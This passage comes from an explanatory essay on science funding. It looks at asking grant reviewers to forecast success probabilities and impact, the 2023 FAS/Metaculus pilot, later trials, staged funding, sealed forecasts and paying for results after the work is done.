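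Multiplying a project's value by its stated chance of success would also give applicants with the riskiest projects the most to gain from exaggerating. Raising a stated chance from 20% to 40% doubles the expected value, while raising it from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. This is a good reason to get the probabilities from reviewers.

### The 2023 pilot

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, tested a version of this method in autumn 2023 with the forecasting website Metaculus. It used five short proposals for focused research organisations, which are non-profits set up to solve one well-defined problem. Wu reports in *Predicting Progress* that the team recruited 20 life scientists to review one proposal each and received 19 complete reviews.

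The team agreed on two milestones with each proposal's authors, one the authors felt confident of reaching and a more ambitious one. Reviewers assumed the project would receive $50 million over five years. For each milestone, they gave the probability that the project would reach it before 2031, and separately forecast its scientific and social impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point meant twice the impact.

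| Proposal | Chance of milestone 1 | Scientific / social impact | Chance of milestone 2 | Scientific / social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7.8 / 7.4 | 41% | 8.2 / 8.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 6.4 / 3.7 | 36% | 8.2 / 7.6 |
| 3 | 68% | 7.1 / 6.5 | 34% | 8.2 / 7.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 6.6 / 3.9 | 47% | 7.1 / 4.2 |
| 5 | 55% | 7.1 / 2.4 | 40% | 6.7 / 2.3 |

Reviewers thought proposal 3 was less likely than proposal 2 to reach either milestone. But a rough calculation from the average scores gives the two about the same expected value, 118 and 114 units, because reviewers expected more from proposal 3's first milestone. About 60% of proposal 2's expected value comes from its second milestone, which reviewers thought it would probably miss. A funder that looked only at the chances of success would have missed this.

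The scale also gives the impact scores far more influence than the probabilities. The team asked a separate group of life scientists to score the average NIH research grant, and the group gave it 5.2 for scientific impact, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A difference of 1.5 points changes the impact by a factor of 2.8, which is larger than the factor between a 34% and an 88% chance of success. Impact is also harder to check than a milestone, so a reviewer who wants to favour a proposal can more safely raise its impact score than its probability.

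The pilot showed that reviewers can do the task, since they completed the forms without extra help. Two thirds of them liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, apart from complaints about how little detail the proposals gave. Some said their probabilities felt like guesswork. One doubted their own ability to guess well but still thought forecasting was better than ordinary reviewing.

The pilot did not measure accuracy. The first milestones cannot be scored until 2031 unless a project reaches them early, and the forecasts apply only if somebody funds the projects. The pilot did not fund any. The team also did not ask the proposal authors for their own probabilities, and it had no control group of ordinary reviews.

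### Later trials

Bento (2025) registered a larger test in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, due to end in December 2025. Each of 133 proposals gets four reviewers. Three use only the standard form. The fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes and gives each a value and a probability, then fills in the same form. The researchers will compare which proposals each method would have funded. They calculate expected value as a simple sum, which avoids the errors in the published formulas.

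Two features of the design will make the results harder to interpret. The last reviewer to join always gets the new form, so any difference could reflect the kind of reviewer who agrees late rather than the form. The design also compares one reviewer's expected value with the average of three standard reviews, which is less noisy, so the two methods would choose different proposals even if the form made no difference. Comparing the standard scores of all four reviewers avoids the second problem.

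Wu and Dworkin report that Franzoni and Stephan were also piloting their method with Novo Nordisk. There seem to be no published results from that pilot or from Bento's trial, and no completed study seems to show that expected-value review picks better projects than ordinary review. A separate experiment by Franzoni will compare individual expert reviewers with groups of different sizes, which should help funders decide how many outsiders to ask.

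### Whether forecasts drive out risky work

The main objection to asking for probabilities is that funders will favour high ones. An applicant with an ambitious project would then have to choose between lying about its chances and proposing something safer.

Reviewers already seem to penalise risk even without stated probabilities. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals of more than 100,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2015 (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, 2025). The NIH renewed risky grants much less often by all four of their measures of risk, which included whether investigators had moved away from their earlier work. The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators and newer areas of research. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores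 more strongly than its strengths did.

Rating a project's chance of success separately from its impact may reduce this penalty. One reviewer in the 2023 pilot said that people who think a project is unlikely to succeed tend to mark down its impact too. This only helps if the funder then uses the expected value, since a committee that sees a 20% chance of success may still reject the proposal for that reason alone.

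Averaging reviewers' scores also disadvantages unusual ideas, because they seldom get high marks from everyone. *Choose Your Moments* surveyed biomedical researchers and found that they valued disagreement among reviewers as well as a high average. It estimates that following the preferences of the most expert researchers would change the decision for 10% of projects near the funding line. A funder can see disagreement among reviewers by collecting a separate probability from each one. If three reviewers say 5%, 10% and 75%, the funder can ask the third why their estimate is so much higher.

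Punishing individual applicants for failure would discourage candour, because someone who honestly states a 20% chance of success should fail four times out of five. Scoring applicants by their accuracy would instead encourage them to choose predictable projects. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 on a project with a 50% chance of success and 0.09 on one with a 90% chance.

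A funder can judge applicants' forecasts without penalizing riskier projects by comparing each applicant's error with an outsider's error on the same project. If the applicant states the true chance of success, p, and the outsider states q, the applicant's expected squared error is smaller by exactly (q − p)², however risky the project is. For example, the applicant's advantage is 0.09 whether the outsider says 10% and the true chance is 40%, or the outsider says 60% and the true chance is 90%. Applicants would do well by this measure only if they knew something about their project that outsiders did not.

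Alternatively, the funder can judge its whole portfolio. If it funds 25 projects that really do have a 20% chance each, it should expect about five successes, though anywhere from one to nine would be unsurprising. The Good Science Project, which argues for reforms to American science funding, adds in an essay that a portfolio's average probability shows whether a funder is taking the risks it claims to take. An agency meant to support high-risk research is probably too cautious if its projects average an 80% chance of success. Recorded forecasts also guard against hindsight bias, because people cannot easily claim they always knew a project would work if reviewers gave it a 30% chance.

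### False precision

Many reviewers feel they cannot tell a 37% chance from a 38% chance. The Good Science Project replies that they can round to the nearest 10 or 25 points, which does very little harm. If a forecaster's exact probabilities are correct, rounding to the nearest 10 points adds about 0.001 to the average Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 25 adds about 0.005. The trial investigators' miscalibration added more than ten times as much, even for positive results, which they forecast best.

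Words are even less precise. The same essay points out that a "skeptical" reviewer may mean a 20% chance or anything below 90%. If reviewers give probabilities instead, the committee can see the difference before it votes.

The more serious worry is that a probability can hide how little the forecaster knows. Franzoni and Stephan compare two proposals that a reviewer gives a 20% chance of success. One uses a method that has worked about a fifth of the time, while the other is so new that the reviewer is guessing. Both get the same expected value, although a funder learns much more from the first forecast. Franzoni and Stephan recommend that reviewers rate their own knowledge before they forecast, and that funders handle a proposal separately if no one is competent to judge it.

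Some research also has no clear definition of success. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a new method that matches the old one under certain conditions and costs 7% less, which one person might call a success and another a failure. The commenter also worried that scoring could favour projects whose outcomes are harder to define. Probabilities are therefore more useful for clinical trials and engineering projects than for open-ended exploration.

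### Milestones and staged payment

A vague milestone makes a project look better than it is. Some reviewers in the 2023 pilot found that researchers could technically reach a milestone without achieving its purpose, which made reaching it more likely but less valuable. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes and publish "promising new interactions". A reviewer suggested splitting it into five steps, including building the gene library, checking that the genes work and testing them against 20 standard viruses.

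Wu concludes that a funder's programme manager or the reviewers should help applicants write their milestones. When one milestone builds on another, the later one should explicitly include the earlier one, or reviewers may not know whether to count the value of both. A milestone can specify the result while leaving the method open. For example, one proposal promised to cut antibiotic resistance by 90% in a 300-gallon fish tank, but the researchers could change the target bacteria if their first choice proved difficult.

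Checkable milestones also let a funder pay in stages and rely less on forecasts. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success and costs $1 million, including $100,000 for an early test. Projects like this pass the test 40% of the time, and half of those that pass succeed. Paying for everything at the start costs $5 million per success. Paying for the test first, and for the rest only if the project passes, costs an average of $460,000 per project, or $2.3 million per success. An applicant who claimed an 80% chance would be no more likely to get the remaining money than an honest one, because that payment depends on the test result.

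Funding a test first saves less money if projects that would have worked fail the test, or if researchers cannot hire good staff without a promise of full funding. The funder also has to stop funding projects that fail the test, which is hard after it has publicly backed them.

Funders have used staged funding for years. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, accepts projects with great technical uncertainty and later drops those that underperform. IceCube began with a small exploratory grant from the US National Science Foundation to find out whether drilling in the ice was feasible. Franzoni and Stephan recommend staged funding when success would clearly be valuable but nobody can estimate its probability. When the value is uncertain, as with an archaeological site known to contain something, they suggest paying for a preliminary exploration and then reviewing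 the project again. When both the probability and the value are unknown, they would give universities general funds and let researchers explore.

### Sealed forecasts and payment for results

A funder could ask applicants to state their probability of success on a separate form and read it only after making the funding decision. Applicants would then gain nothing on that grant by exaggerating. The funder could still use the number to decide how closely to follow the project, and could eventually compare applicants' forecasts with those of its own staff.

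Sealing forecasts so that they cannot affect funding decisions removes only one cause of inflation. NeurIPS authors were far too optimistic even though their answers could not affect decisions, so the funder would still have to correct sealed forecasts. Applicants must also trust that their forecasts will stay sealed, and they may still exaggerate if they think the forecasts will affect their next application. The record of forecasts and outcomes would cover mostly funded projects, though a partial lottery would add some that the funder would otherwise have turned down.

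No funder seems to have tried sealed forecasts with applicants. The closest practice is at Open Philanthropy, where staff make forecasts, but Wu and Dworkin note that these do not directly influence funding decisions. Wu suggests that American agencies start with a non-binding trial in which some review panels make forecasts but choose grants as usual. The agencies could then compare the chosen projects with those the forecasts would have favoured, and score the forecasts when the funded projects end.

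Some funders avoid forecasts by paying after the work is done. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) notes that reviewers can see the results of finished work but can only guess how a proposal's results will change their minds. Suppose a researcher thinks a surprising idea has a 50% chance of being right and reviewers think it has a 10% chance. Reviewers will judge the proposal by their own estimate, but if payment comes after the results, the researcher can expect to be paid half the time. Researchers can then act on their own forecasts without persuading anyone, and they bear the cost if they are wrong.

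A funder that pays only after a project succeeds has to offer more than one that pays upfront, because the applicant might get nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* gives the example of a $20,000 grant for a conference with a 50% chance of going well. A funder that paid only if it went well would have to pay $40,000 to offer the same amount on average. Paying afterward also excludes researchers without savings or backers to cover their costs in the meantime.

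Astral Codex Ten tested an impact market with the prediction market company Manifold Markets. Investors paid for 18 forecasting-related projects, hoping to sell their shares of any successes to funders who had promised at least $20,000 in total. *Impact market mini grants results* reports that some projects collapsed and cost their investors everything they had put in, while others became worth far more than the investors had predicted. The investors misjudged many of the projects even though they were outsiders with their own money at stake. But they bore the losses on the failures, so the funders did not have to rely on anyone's forecast.
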